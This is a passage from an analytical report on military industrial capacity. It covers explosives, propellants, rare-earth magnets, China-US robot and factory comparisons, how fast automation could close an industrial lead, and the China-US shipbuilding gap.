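Finland's Forcit also plans a TNT plant for later in the decade, according to Resilience Media. The Kentucky TNT plant is now due only a few months after November 2028, the date Defense Daily gave when the Army signed the contract. But the new date may be unreliable, because the plant's builder belongs to the Turkish company whose shell-making line failed in Texas.

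### How much explosive would the weapons need?

A 155 mm shell holds about 11 kilograms of explosive. For small attack drones, the table assumes one kilogram each.

| Weapons made in a year | Explosive needed |
|---|---|
| 432,000 shells (the American rate in March 2026) | about 4,800 tonnes |
| 1.2 million shells (the American target of 100,000 a month) | about 13,200 tonnes |
| 10 million drones (roughly Ukraine's current output) | 10,000 tonnes |
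| 100 million drones | 100,000 tonnes |

The 6,000 tonnes of Polish TNT that the United States buys each year could fill about 45,000 shells a month if all of it went into shells. That is more than American plants make now, so TNT probably isn't limiting production. The same supply would fall well short of what 100,000 shells a month would need, unless the Army used a different filling for many of them.

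Nitro-Chem's current output and the three European projects with stated capacities add up to about 26,000 tonnes of TNT a year. A hundred million drones would need nearly four times as much, and shell makers would compete for the same supply. Swebal estimates that Russia makes more than 50,000 tonnes a year, though Swebal sells TNT and benefits if Europe worries about the gap.

The United States has made enough explosive for 100 million small drones before. During the Second World War, its plants produced more than a million pounds a day, or about 165,000 tonnes a year, but most of that capacity is gone.

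If most new drones carried warheads, explosives would probably run short before propellers, which Denain and Rivière expect to be the tightest limit.

### Nitrocellulose

Europe makes between 4,500 and 10,000 tonnes of nitrocellulose a year but needs close to 20,000, according to the European Policy Centre's *Running on empty* (2025). Nitrocellulose is usually made from linters, the short fibres left on cotton seeds after ginning. The head of Rheinmetall has estimated that China supplies about 70 percent of Europe's linters, according to Padovan's *Why cotton fibres could be key in the global arms race*.

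Russia has shown that an arms industry can partly escape its dependence on imported cotton. Its propellant plants used to rely almost entirely on cotton from Central Asia. Since 2023 they have very probably replaced some of it with Russian wood and flax, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. Russia made about 7 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds in 2025, more than 17 times as many as in 2021. The shortage is now in concentrated nitric acid, which only two Russian plants make in large quantities.

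Rheinmetall is also testing wood fibre, and says it has a four-year reserve of nitrocellulose. Defence Matters warns that changing the fibre can require lengthy recertification, because propellant must burn the same way every time for shells to land where they are aimed.

The only American plant that makes nitrocellulose, a propellant ingredient, is at Radford, Virginia, according to Forecast International's *The Energetics Bottleneck Threatening U.S. Munitions Production* (2026). The plant has not been making a high grade of nitrocellulose that Army shells need. Another propellant ingredient, nitroguanidine, comes from a single German company.

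In *Radford moves to commissioning phase of a new nitrocellulose facility*, BAE Systems, which operates the Radford plant, expected to spend most of 2021 commissioning a new, highly automated facility there. In its 2025 report, as Minadeo describes it, the Army expected a new Radford facility to start limited production in the summer of 2026 and reach full capability only at the end of 2030. This is probably the same facility, and if so, it was delayed by years despite being highly automated.

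### Rocket motors

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that American Pacific, in Cedar City, Utah, is the only American source of ammonium perchlorate. Utah Business (2025) describes a new production line, due for completion in 2026, that will cost up to $100 million and increase the company's capacity by more than half.

Interceptors need so little perchlorate that losing the only plant is a greater danger than demand exceeding its output. American Pacific also supplied the perchlorate for the two boosters that launched NASA's Artemis II mission around the moon in April, according to Utah Business (2026). Those boosters hold about 1,250 tonnes of propellant, most of it perchlorate. A Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor weighs just over 300 kilograms, so all 2,000 that the Pentagon wants to buy each year by 2030 would together weigh less than the perchlorate in that one launch.

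In 1988, an explosion at a plant in Nevada destroyed about half of America's perchlorate capacity. The government guaranteed purchases from a replacement plant in Cedar City, which restored a second producer within 17 months, according to Defense Tech Signals. The other producer left the market in 1998 after orders fell.

Turning perchlorate into motors is slower and depends on other scarce ingredients. The company Helicon wants to become the second supplier of the rubbery material that binds the propellant. It expects to need 18 months to two years after it gets funding before it can sell any.

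New rocket motor makers are also entering the market. Anduril planned to reach 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026, according to GovExec's *Anduril becomes third US supplier of rocket motors, company says* (2025). Prometheus Energetics broke ground on a plant in Indiana in February (Indiana Economic Development Corporation, 2026). But a plant set up for small rockets may be unable to make the large motors that interceptors need, so total motor counts can be misleading. The Pentagon expects more than 2,100 interceptors in 2027, about 70 percent more than the year before, SpaceNews reports.

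### Which of these steps could robots shorten?

Explosives plants keep their buildings far apart and limit how much explosive each may hold, so that an accident in one does not set off the next. Doubling output can therefore require more land and new permits. Swebal, for example, needed approval from an environmental court before it could build. Much of the equipment also has few other uses, so there is no large civilian industry to convert.

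Engineers then have to test new materials, checking that an explosive withstands heat, cold, rough handling and years of storage, and that every batch behaves alike. AI could design better tests and predict some results, but it can't safely replace all the tests, since a mistake might destroy a gun and kill its crew.

Robots help most with the danger of making explosives. If machines do the mixing, filling and cleaning, a plant can run at night and accept some risks that would be intolerable with workers inside. A blast could still wreck the equipment and harm people nearby. Continuous processing also reduces the danger, because material flows through small equipment instead of sitting in large batches, so less of it can explode at once. Critical Materials Group, an American start-up, is working on modular automated plants for energetics but has not yet shown what they can produce.

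The Kentucky TNT plant should take a little over four years from contract to completion. If drone assembly doubled every year, as Binder expects automated industry to do, it would grow about 19-fold in that time. A government that waited until it had built its drone factories to order explosives plants would have millions of unarmed drones.

A weapons producer could build the explosives plants first. RDX can keep for decades, while a drone's radio and software may be out of date within months. Stockpiling explosives early and assembling the drones later would remove much of the mismatch between explosives supply and drone production, provided someone paid for the explosives years before they were needed.

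### Magnets

Magnets containing the rare-earth element neodymium are strong enough to make motors small and light. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium helps them keep their strength when hot. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but separating them from one another is difficult and polluting. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and it has a similar share of magnet production.

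Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of any of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Delayed magnet shipments nearly stopped production at German car-parts makers and halted work on Tesla's Optimus robot, according to RUSI. In October 2025, China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. It paused the October controls after Xi and Trump met, and in November 2026 it extended the pause only to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

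The pause gives arms makers little relief, because the April licensing requirements remain in force. The European Union's security research institute finds that China systematically denies critical materials for defence use (EUISS, 2026). In early 2026 China also stopped exporting some materials to Japan, after Japan's prime minister suggested that Japanese forces might intervene in a conflict over Taiwan.

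New plants outside China are still small. MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, produced about 45,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxides in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in the company and guarantee it a minimum price. MP plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year after a new plant opens in about 2028. Neo Performance Materials opened a plant in Estonia in September 2025 with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes.

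Even these amounts could supply many small drones. If each motor contains 5 grams of magnets, 100 million drones with four motors each would need 2,000 tonnes, the initial capacity of the Estonian plant. Humanoids need far more magnets, at roughly 3 kilograms each, so 10 million of them would need 30,000 tonnes, three times MP's planned capacity. A magnet shortage could therefore slow the growth of a robot workforce more than the production of attack drones.

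Dysprosium and terbium may stay scarce for longer than the magnets, since China does nearly all the refining. Designers can reduce the need for them. A one-way drone's motor has to last only one flight, so it can use less of them, and a robot bolted to a factory floor can use a heavier motor without rare earths. Building new mines and refineries takes longer than redesigning motors. After China cut rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan financed an Australian producer, but a decade later Japan still bought more than half of its rare earths from China.

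### Batteries and gallium

Batteries for 100 million small drones would take just over 1 percent of world output, or about 5 percent of what countries other than China make. The bigger risk is that those countries' battery plants use Chinese materials and equipment. The controls that China has paused until January also cover some graphite materials and, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026), lithium battery technology.

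Gallium goes into chips for radars and radios, so a shortage would affect missiles and air defences more than cheap drones. China's general ban on selling gallium to the United States is suspended until 27 January 2027, but its ban on sales to American military users remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The world uses only hundreds of tonnes of gallium a year, and aluminium refineries can recover it as a by-product. A few new recovery plants could meet military needs if governments paid for them.

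### Which shortages would last?

The chemical shortages would probably end sooner in a major war than peacetime schedules suggest. The United States replaced its lost perchlorate plant in 17 months even in peacetime, and it began mass-producing RDX soon after chemists found a faster way to make it in 1941. A government that guaranteed orders and waived permits might build a TNT plant in about two years. RDX production would be harder to expand, partly because one of its ingredients is also used to make heroin and is subject to international trade controls.

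Redesigning weapons could ease shortages sooner. The explosive in one 155 mm shell is enough for 11 small drones, so an army with accurate drones could destroy more targets with the same supply. In both world wars, armies stretched their TNT by mixing it with cheaper explosives, and mines and quarries still use cheap explosives in very large quantities. Weaker explosives need bigger warheads, however, and therefore bigger drones. Compromises are harder to make in missile interceptors, because a heavier or less predictable motor may make them miss.

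Heavy rare earth refining and magnet production for millions of robots would probably take the longest to expand outside China, likely most of a decade at the pace Japan managed. Transformative AI might shorten the engineering work, but the first new refineries would still need ore, equipment and time to build. China would reach most of these limits later than its rivals because it already has the magnets, the cotton linters and almost a third of the world's production of ammonia, which most military explosives depend on.

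## How large is China's lead in factories and robots, and would it last?

China's factories make far more than America's, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. China has less than twice America's manufacturing value added, but more than nine times as many new industrial robots.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
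| Industrial robots in use, end of 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 | 5.1 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9.2 |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 | 0.6 |
| Humanoids sold, 2025 | over 10,000 | under 500 | over 20 |
| Share of world machine tool output, by value | about a third | under a tenth | roughly 4 |
| Electricity capacity added, 2024 | 429 GW | 51 GW | 8.4 |

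The value-added figures come from the World Bank and use market exchange rates, which understate the physical gap. The economist Richard Baldwin estimated in 2024 that China accounted for 35 percent of the world's gross manufacturing output, almost three times the United States' 12 percent. Gross output counts a motor when its maker sells it and again as part of the finished drone. This raises the total for a country with long domestic supply chains, though those supply chains would themselves be an advantage in a war.

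### Robots in use

The International Federation of Robotics' newest installation figures are for 2025. For 2024, Urbanski's commentary for RUSI gives 295,000 installations in China and 32,200 in the United States. The Chinese figure is correct, but the American one is probably an error, since the federation's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) gives 34,200. China therefore installed 8.6 times as many robots as the United States in 2024, and the ratio has risen slightly since.

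The number of robots in use in the United States grew by 3 percent in 2024, or about 11,500, so roughly two-thirds of the robots installed that year replaced retired ones. China's stock grew by about 272,000, nearly as many as it installed, according to the Japan Robot Association's table *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*. China's lead in robots in use would therefore keep growing for years even if its installations levelled off.

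The United States still has more robots per factory worker than China. It ranks 8th and China 19th, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, a Spanish trade report on the International Federation of Robotics' November data. The federation's earlier *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China third, level with Germany and Japan. The federation has since used newer official employment data, and RoboticsTomorrow's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* gives China's rank for 2024 as 22nd. China's rank fell because it had far more factory workers than the federation had assumed, while its number of robots was unchanged.

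China had about 122 million factory workers in 2024 and the United States had 13 million, estimated by dividing each country's robots by its robot density (robots per worker). To match today's American density, China would need about 3.9 million robots, which would take six or seven years at the recent pace. Meanwhile, it can expand production with people in a way the United States can't.

The gap is widest in the industries closest to making machines and drones. Chinese metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44 percent more than a year earlier, and electronics firms installed 96,400, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). In the United States, where carmakers are the largest buyers, each of these industries installed only about 3,000, according to preliminary figures from the International Federation of Robotics.

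Even in China, growth in the robot stock slowed from 28 percent in 2021 to 15.5 percent in 2024, and the federation expects sales there to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. Foreign brands still supply 45 percent of China's new robots.

### Humanoids, power and machine tools

Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while all American makers together sold fewer than 500. Urbanski adds that the parts for a Western robot cost nearly three times as much as those for a Chinese one. Because most humanoids still do little useful work, the cost gap probably matters more than the sales gap. Denain and Rivière find a similar pattern in four-legged robots, where Chinese makers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by over 90 percent and sell basic models for about $1,600.

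About five-sixths of the electricity capacity China added in 2024 was solar and wind, which run at full output only part of the time. Most American additions were solar and batteries, so comparing the two countries' additions is still reasonably fair.

China is strong in the quantity of its machine tools but weaker in their quality. Its factories still import many of their most precise machines and electronic controllers from Japan and Germany, both American allies. In a long war, China would have to make this equipment itself or do without it.

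### What lights-out factories automate

Changying Precision, which makes phone parts in Dongguan, has an early, well-documented lights-out factory in China. In 2015 the company installed 60 robot arms on ten production lines that had needed 650 workers. Computer-controlled machine tools cut the parts, and driverless carts carried them. About 60 people stayed, including three to monitor each line, and the general manager hoped to reduce the total to 20. The defect rate reportedly fell from over 25 percent to under 5 percent.

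The reported gain in output is harder to believe. Chinese state media said that monthly output rose from 8,000 pieces per person to 21,000. If both numbers are per person, total output fell by about three-quarters, because the plant had less than a tenth of its former staff. Either the factory was making far fewer parts or the reports mixed two measures.

Xiaomi's newer phone factory in Beijing has a planned capacity of ten million phones a year, or about one every three seconds. Phones suit automated production because they are small and rigid, and a factory makes millions of identical copies. Engineers can also design the phone and the production line together. People still maintain the equipment, deal with unusual faults and prepare the line for the next model.

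Similar plants could make circuit boards, batteries and motors for drones. They would be less useful for a missile with annual production of only a few hundred, because setting up the line costs so much. Binder's industrial explosion also needs robots that can repair machines and build new factories, and a lights-out phone plant is no evidence that robots can do either.

### From civilian robot maker to military supplier

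China's military can benefit from the country's robot companies without converting them into arms companies. Urbanski, citing an analysis in *War on the Rocks*, describes a system of incentives, certifications and procurement platforms that turns commercial firms, including Unitree, into suppliers of the Chinese armed forces. The incentives make military work attractive to companies that already have plenty of civilian customers. Certification allows them to sell to the military, and the platforms show their products to military buyers.

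Armed forces can also use a robot without its maker's help. In 2022, Unitree and several Western companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, and Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military. In 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's carrying a rifle on its back in an exercise with Cambodia.

Purpose-built weapons can share parts with civilian robots. At an arms fair in Riyadh in February 2026, a state-linked Chinese company showed a production-ready robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles. Such a machine may use the same actuators, batteries and sensors as a warehouse robot, in which case large civilian sales would make it cheaper.

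Civilian sales don't show whether the weapons work. China has not fought a war since 1979, but it is training robots for combat in dedicated centres. Urbanski also thinks China could obtain Russia's data from the war in Ukraine, because Russia needs Chinese components.

### The American position

The United States is strongest in the software and chips that would run an automated economy. Urbanski says it leads in autonomy software, partly because of Waymo's and Tesla's driverless cars. Some of that skill should carry over to weapons, though weapons also have to cope with jamming and enemy fire, which driverless cars don't face.

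As of late 2026, the strongest public AI models are American and the best Chinese ones are some months behind, so Urbanski goes too far in thinking that the American lead in models has disappeared. But Chinese developers have narrowed the gap partly by training their models on the output of American ones, and they could do so again. Chips are harder to copy, and American companies design the most advanced AI chips. China cannot get the newest ones from Nvidia. But most of these chips are made in Taiwan, where a war with China could stop production.

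Some newer American defence companies are trying to make factories more productive. In January 2025, Anduril chose a site near Columbus, Ohio, for Arsenal-1, a plant of about 5 million square feet that it planned to open about 18 months later. Anduril expects the plant to employ about 4,000 people, so it will be far from fully automated. The company relies more on simple designs than on automation. Its uncrewed fighter, Fury, for example, uses a business-jet engine and many parts that ordinary machine shops can make.

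Hadrian, a Californian company, makes precision metal parts for aerospace and defence firms. Its software automates much of the work of turning a design into instructions for machine tools, a job that normally takes an experienced machinist. Hadrian says it can train people with no machining background in about 30 days. In July 2025 it announced a 270,000-square-foot factory in Mesa, Arizona, with 350 jobs.

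Anduril and Hadrian are trying to get more from each worker without removing workers altogether. This may be wise for now, given how badly things have gone at the Army's highly automated shell plant in Texas.

China has had a national policy on robots for longer than the United States has. It launched its robotics strategy ten years ago, and its plan for 2026–2030 steers AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). A3, an American trade group, has asked Congress for a Federal Robotics Office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots, all of which would profit its members.

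### How long a head start would close the gap?

Suppose that one country automates first and its output doubles every d years. Its rival starts with R times as much output and doesn't grow. After t years, the first country's output has multiplied by 2^(t/d), so it draws level when:

2^(t/d) = R

Taking logarithms to base two gives the head start it needs:

t = d × log₂R

If output doubles every year, a twofold gap takes one year to close and a ninefold gap takes 3.2 years. On the measures in the table above, the United States would need about eight months to match China's manufacturing value added and 2.4 years to match its robots in use.

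A real rival would keep growing. If the rival's output doubles every D years, the gap closes more slowly:

t = log₂R ÷ (1/d − 1/D)

China's robot stock grew by 15.5 percent in 2024, a rate that would double it in 4.8 years. Assuming that China's whole industry grows this fast is generous to China, but it shows how the result changes.

The leader would also have to get through the slow first years that Binder expects. The third row below shows a case in which only a tenth of the leader's industry is automated at the start and the rest doesn't grow.

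| Assumptions | Head start to close a twofold gap | Head start to close a ninefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leader doubles every year, rival stands still | 1.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Leader doubles every year, rival grows 15.5% a year | 1.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Only a tenth of the leader's industry doubles every year, rival stands still | 3.5 years | 6.3 years |
| Leader doubles every two years, rival grows 15.5% a year | 3.4 years | 10.9 years |

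All these calculations assume that the rival doesn't automate during the head start. Once it does, the ratio between the two countries' output stops changing if the rival's output doubles as quickly. A country with a six-month lead would have multiplied its relative output by only 1.4 by then, even if its output doubled every year from the first day. This isn't enough to overcome China's lead on any of the measures of total output. The current American lead in AI models is a matter of months, so it is too short, or barely long enough, to close that gap.

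The second country to automate might also grow faster. Suppose that after automation, Chinese output doubles every 12 months because China builds factories faster, while American output doubles every 18 months. If China began with twice as much industry as the United States, but the United States automated three years earlier, American output would be twice China's when China started. China would catch up three years later.

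### An AI lead against an industrial lead

Aschenbrenner and others who expect the leader in AI to dominate think its lead will grow. If AI does most AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger difference in ability. The leader could then design better robots and get more from its existing workers and machines, which would shorten its doubling time. It could also refuse to sell chips to its rival. China might then have millions of robot bodies but too little computing power to run them, although simple factory tasks may need only cheap chips.

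In a Forethought podcast, the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a government could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. China would have several advantages. It already makes the machine tools, motors and batteries that the first automated factories would need. Its suppliers, assemblers and customers are often in the same industrial clusters, which lets them improve parts quickly. Its government can also approve factories and power stations over local objections, and hold down consumption to pay for them.

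China's permissive rules may give it less of an advantage than they seem to. Binder notes that if one American state banned the robots, builders could move to another. China's government might also hesitate, since rapid automation would threaten the jobs of about 122 million factory workers. But if the whole United States gave up the technology and China did not, Binder expects that China would soon have a vastly larger industry.

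Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be equivalent to a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the time a rich economy takes to double at ordinary growth rates, which is roughly 30 years. But an economy that doubles by building more of the same machines doesn't gain 30 years of new technology.

China's lead in manufacturing is harder to copy than the American lead in AI. A company can copy a stolen AI model in hours, and a rival can learn from a model's answers without stealing it, but neither method can reproduce a machine tool industry. The United States could still overtake China if it kept its best models and chips to itself for several years and used that time to build factories. If it kept its AI lead but built slowly, China could automate later and still produce more.

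## What does the gap in shipbuilding mean for naval power?

China's lead over the United States is far wider in shipbuilding than in manufacturing as a whole. Chinese yards completed 52.6 percent of the world's new ship tonnage in 2025, South Korean yards 27.6 percent and Japanese yards 14 percent, according to the Japan Ship Exporters' Association's *Current Status of Japan Shipbuilding Industry*. A Modern War Institute commentary puts the American share at 0.1 percent. China also won 66 percent of new orders that year, and its yards now have enough orders for more than five years of work at their current pace.

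Almost all of this tonnage is merchant shipping. The gap in warships is much smaller, and the United States still leads on some measures.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyers and cruisers launched in about ten years | 31 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Nuclear submarines launched, 2021–25 | 10 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Warships over 1,000 tonnes | 234 | 219 | 1.1 |
| Battle force ships, including support ships | over 370 | 296 | over 1.2 |
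| Vertical launch cells | about 4,400 | about 9,900 | 0.4 |
| Nuclear submarines in service | 12 | 66 | 0.2 |

Most of these figures come from CSIS's *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup* and describe the fleets as of about 2023. The count of submarine launches is from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, as reported by Breaking Defense (2026), and the battle force totals are from the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025).

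A vertical launch cell is a tube in a ship's hull that holds a missile ready to fire, so the number of cells roughly measures how much a fleet can shoot before reloading. The Lowy Institute's *China's naval growth goes vertical* counts 4,432 Chinese cells in 2025 and projects 8,896 in 2035, slightly fewer than the United States has today. CSIS's forecast that China would overtake the United States in cells by 2027 now looks much too early.

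The American fleet is also heavier, at over 4 million tonnes according to PierNext. Aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships make up about 90 percent of its lead in tonnage, so the value of that lead depends on whether these large ships could survive near China. The American lead in nuclear submarines is safer. China would need about 90 years to catch up at recent launch rates if neither country retired any submarines, but the United States will retire many old ones.

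### The 232-times figure

In 2023 a slide from the US Navy's Office of Naval Intelligence began circulating online. It put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 23.25 million gross tons and America's at less than 100,000, a ratio of about 232 to 1. *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity* (Trevithick, 2023) reports that the Navy confirmed the slide was real, but said it relied on public data and was not a thorough study of Chinese commercial shipbuilding. Defence writers often repeat the ratio without this caveat, as *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* does.

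The slide's figure is a poor guide to warship building because it is in gross tonnage, which measures a ship's enclosed volume. Empty space in a tanker's hold counts as much as the same volume of a destroyer filled with wiring, radar equipment and missiles. One large oil tanker can measure 160,000 gross tons, more than the slide's figure for the United States. Compensated gross tonnage, which the OECD (2026) uses, is fairer because it gives more weight to ships that take more work to build.

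The ratio is also unstable because the American number is so small. The shares for 2025 would give a ratio of about 500, even though the productivity of American yards has not halved since 2023. Not all Chinese yards work closely with the navy, and those with the closest military ties build 40 percent of China's commercial tonnage, according to a CSIS study republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). Counting only those yards would cut the ratio from 232 to about 93, and most of the remaining tonnage would still be merchant ships.

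China's merchant yards do help its navy, however. Four of the largest built 39 warships between 2019 and 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *China building submarines faster than US*. Warships and merchant ships can share docks, cranes and steelworkers. Foreign companies buy 75 percent of the ships built at these dual-use yards, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*, and so help pay for facilities that the navy can use. The 232-times figure is therefore a better guide to capacity for repairs and cargo ships than to capacity for destroyers.

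### Why warships take so long

A shipyard cuts steel plates, welds them into panels and joins the panels into large blocks. Workers fit pipes and cables inside each block before the yard assembles the blocks into a hull. If the design changes late, workers may have to cut open finished blocks.

Commercial builders avoid this by finishing the design first, and typically deliver a large ship within about four years of the contract, while the US Navy commonly takes more than a decade. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), testimony to Congress by a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), makes this comparison and describes the state of current programmes.

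| Programme | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arleigh Burke destroyers, newest version | 22 to 58 months late, up from 8 to 33 a year earlier |
| Virginia-class attack submarines | yards building about one a year against a goal of two |
| Columbia-class missile submarines | first boat at least 18 months late |
| Constellation-class frigates | Navy cancelled four of six |
| Polar Security Cutter (icebreaker) | first ship nine years late |
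| Offshore Patrol Cutter | first ship over five years late |

The Constellation frigate programme shows the risk of ordering ships before their design is finished. The Navy ordered six for more than $3.4 billion before completing the basic design, and more than three years into construction the detailed work on the ship's systems was only 87 percent complete. Seapower's *All of Our Programs Are a Mess, SECNAV Said of Shipbuilding* quotes John Phelan, then Navy secretary, as saying that even the best-performing programme was six months late and 57 percent over budget.

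Yards are also short of welders, pipefitters and machinists. Many new workers leave because they can earn about the same in easier jobs. Higher wages help, but they draw some workers from other shipyards. A yard building ships for the Coast Guard lost several workers in two weeks after a nearby yard raised its pay with the Navy's help.

More money has not quickly produced more docks either. In 2018 the Navy estimated that 14 dry dock projects at its repair yards would cost $4.5 billion. By 2022 it expected the first two alone to cost more than $5 billion.

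Most American warships have only one builder, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *United States Must Improve Its Shipbuilding Capacity*, so the Navy can't turn to another yard when one falls behind. A yard can pay other firms to build some of its blocks, but many of those firms also lack workers. The Pentagon has spent more than $10 billion on submarine yards and their suppliers since 2018 and still can't say how much more it will need. China also depends on one major yard, Bohai, for its nuclear submarines, according to Forecast International's *Production and Power* (2026).

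### How much can shipyards automate?

Large shipyards already use machines to cut plates and weld flat panels. Work inside hull blocks is harder to automate because the spaces are cramped and the joints often differ. Builders also get less repetition from a navy that orders a few complicated ships than from a shipping line that orders twenty identical tankers.

South Korean companies have published some of the clearest numbers. Samsung Heavy Industries said in 2024 that its laser robot could weld a two-metre seam in a gas carrier's tank in about one minute, compared with five for the older method. HD Hyundai aims to raise productivity by 30 percent and cut building times by 30 percent by 2030. In 2025 it planned to have a prototype humanoid welding robot by the end of 2026.

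The reported time savings in China and the United States come mainly from planning and design. Chinese naval designers said in 2023 that an AI program had laid out a warship's electrical systems in a day, work they estimated would take people almost a year. In December 2025 the US Navy announced a $448 million software programme called Ship OS. In a trial at the submarine builder Electric Boat, the software cut one scheduling task from 160 hours to under ten minutes.

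These savings apply to single tasks, and the companies and navies reporting them have reasons to present them favourably. If welding were a fifth of the labour in a ship and robots did all of it five times faster, total labour would fall by only 16 percent. Robots able to do most yard work would make a much larger difference, especially in the United States, where workers are scarce. They could also work through the night in existing docks, but unfinished designs and late parts would still delay the ships.

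### Losses, repairs and cargo in a war

In war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS published in 2023, China lost 52 major surface warships and the United States lost between 7 and 20. The United States also typically lost two aircraft carriers. China still had more surface warships than the United States and could continue the naval battle.

Neither country could replace such losses quickly. The United States has launched about 11 destroyers in ten years, so at that pace it would need 6 to 18 years to replace 7 to 20 ships. China's four big yards would need six to seven years to build 52 warships. Both countries would presumably build faster in wartime, and China has many more docks and workers that it could move from merchant shipbuilding. But a destroyer begun at the start of a war would probably not fight in it unless the war lasted for years.

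Simple cargo ships are easier to build quickly. During the Second World War, American yards cut the average time to build a Liberty ship, a standard freighter, from about 230 days to 42. Today, China could expand this kind of production more easily than any other country.

Repair matters sooner than replacement, because a damaged ship may be repaired in months, while a new one takes years to build. The GAO warned in 2021 that the US Navy had not had to repair several battle-damaged ships in quick succession since 1945, and had given up much of its capacity to do so. Its yards have trouble keeping up even in peacetime. In November 2022, 18 of its 50 attack submarines were in maintenance or waiting for it, nearly twice the share the Navy wanted. According to the intelligence slide, China has more than 50 dry docks large enough for an aircraft carrier. China would also be fighting close to its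 own ports, although its docks would be within reach of American missiles.

More than 90 percent of American military supplies travel by sea. North American companies own only 4 percent of the world's cargo-carrying capacity, while owners in China have about 15 percent, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Greek and Japanese owners together have about a quarter, so the United States could hire ships instead of building them. But it would have to find owners and crews willing to sail into a war zone, and American yards would struggle to replace any ships lost.

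### American laws and allied shipyards

The White House published a Maritime Action Plan in February 2026 and has requested more than $65 billion for shipbuilding in its 2027 budget. Part of the money would support a "Golden Fleet" that includes a new battleship. A new frigate will use an existing design with few changes, as the GAO advised, but the battleship needs a new design and could repeat the Constellation's problems.

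Congress has moved more slowly. The SHIPS for America Act would subsidize American yards and build up a fleet of 250 American-flagged merchant ships. In late October, 119 lawmakers were still asking for parts of it to go into the annual defence bill (Schuler (2026), *More Than 100 Lawmakers Push to Include SHIPS for America Act*). The House had passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, and Democrats had blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war with Iran (Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The bill left out a proposal for special maritime development zones (Murray (2026), *National Defense Bill Lacks Maritime Prosperity Zones*). The Waterways Journal's *Senate Panel Eyes Small Shipyard Funding* (2026) describes a record $110 million for grants to small yards, less than 0.2 percent of the White House's shipbuilding request.

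Korean companies have brought money and experience to American shipyards. Hanwha bought a shipyard in Philadelphia in 2024 and said in 2025 that it would invest $5 billion there to raise output from fewer than two ships a year to as many as 20. South Korea promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding as part of a 2025 trade deal. Both investments are still plans, and the Philadelphia yard has to hire from the same short supply of welders as its neighbours.

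Repairing ships in Asia avoids that problem. Hanwha overhauled the *Wally Schirra*, a US Navy cargo ship, in South Korea in about six months, finishing in March 2025. Japanese yards already repair American warships based in Japan. But American law generally prevents foreign yards from overhauling Navy ships based in the United States.

Building warships abroad would add the most capacity, but Congress is resisting it. The president can waive the ban on foreign construction, but in June a Senate committee voted to remove that power (Barrett 2026, *Congress seeks to limit US Navy vessels built in foreign shipyards*).

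Allied yards have limited spare capacity. South Korea and Japan together completed about 79 percent as much tonnage as China in 2025, but won only 43 percent as much in new orders. Japan's berths are almost full through 2029. The Japanese government wants to double capacity to 18 million gross tons by 2035, according to Marina Civil's *China maintains shipbuilding dominance as rivals pursue strategic shifts*. Japan's shipbuilding workforce has fallen from roughly 250,000 in the 1980s to about 71,000, so the plan probably depends on automation.

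### Can uncrewed craft replace warships?

Ukraine has used small boats effectively against a stronger navy. Its explosive boats, about 5.5 metres long, sank several Russian warships in early 2024. Together with missiles, they helped drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. But Ukraine was fighting in an enclosed sea, against targets a few hundred kilometres from its coast. Taiwan is about 2,700 kilometres from Guam, the nearest large base on American soil. To fight near Taiwan, boats this small would have to start from Taiwan itself, nearby Japanese islands or a larger ship.

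Larger uncrewed vessels could cross the Pacific and carry missiles. In 2025 the US Navy asked companies for a vessel with room for two 40-foot containers. An existing container launcher holds four missiles, so each vessel could carry eight. Twelve vessels would match the 96 launch cells of a destroyer.

They would not match its defences. The naval analyst Wayne Hughes described missile combat with a simple equation:

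L = (M − dB) / h

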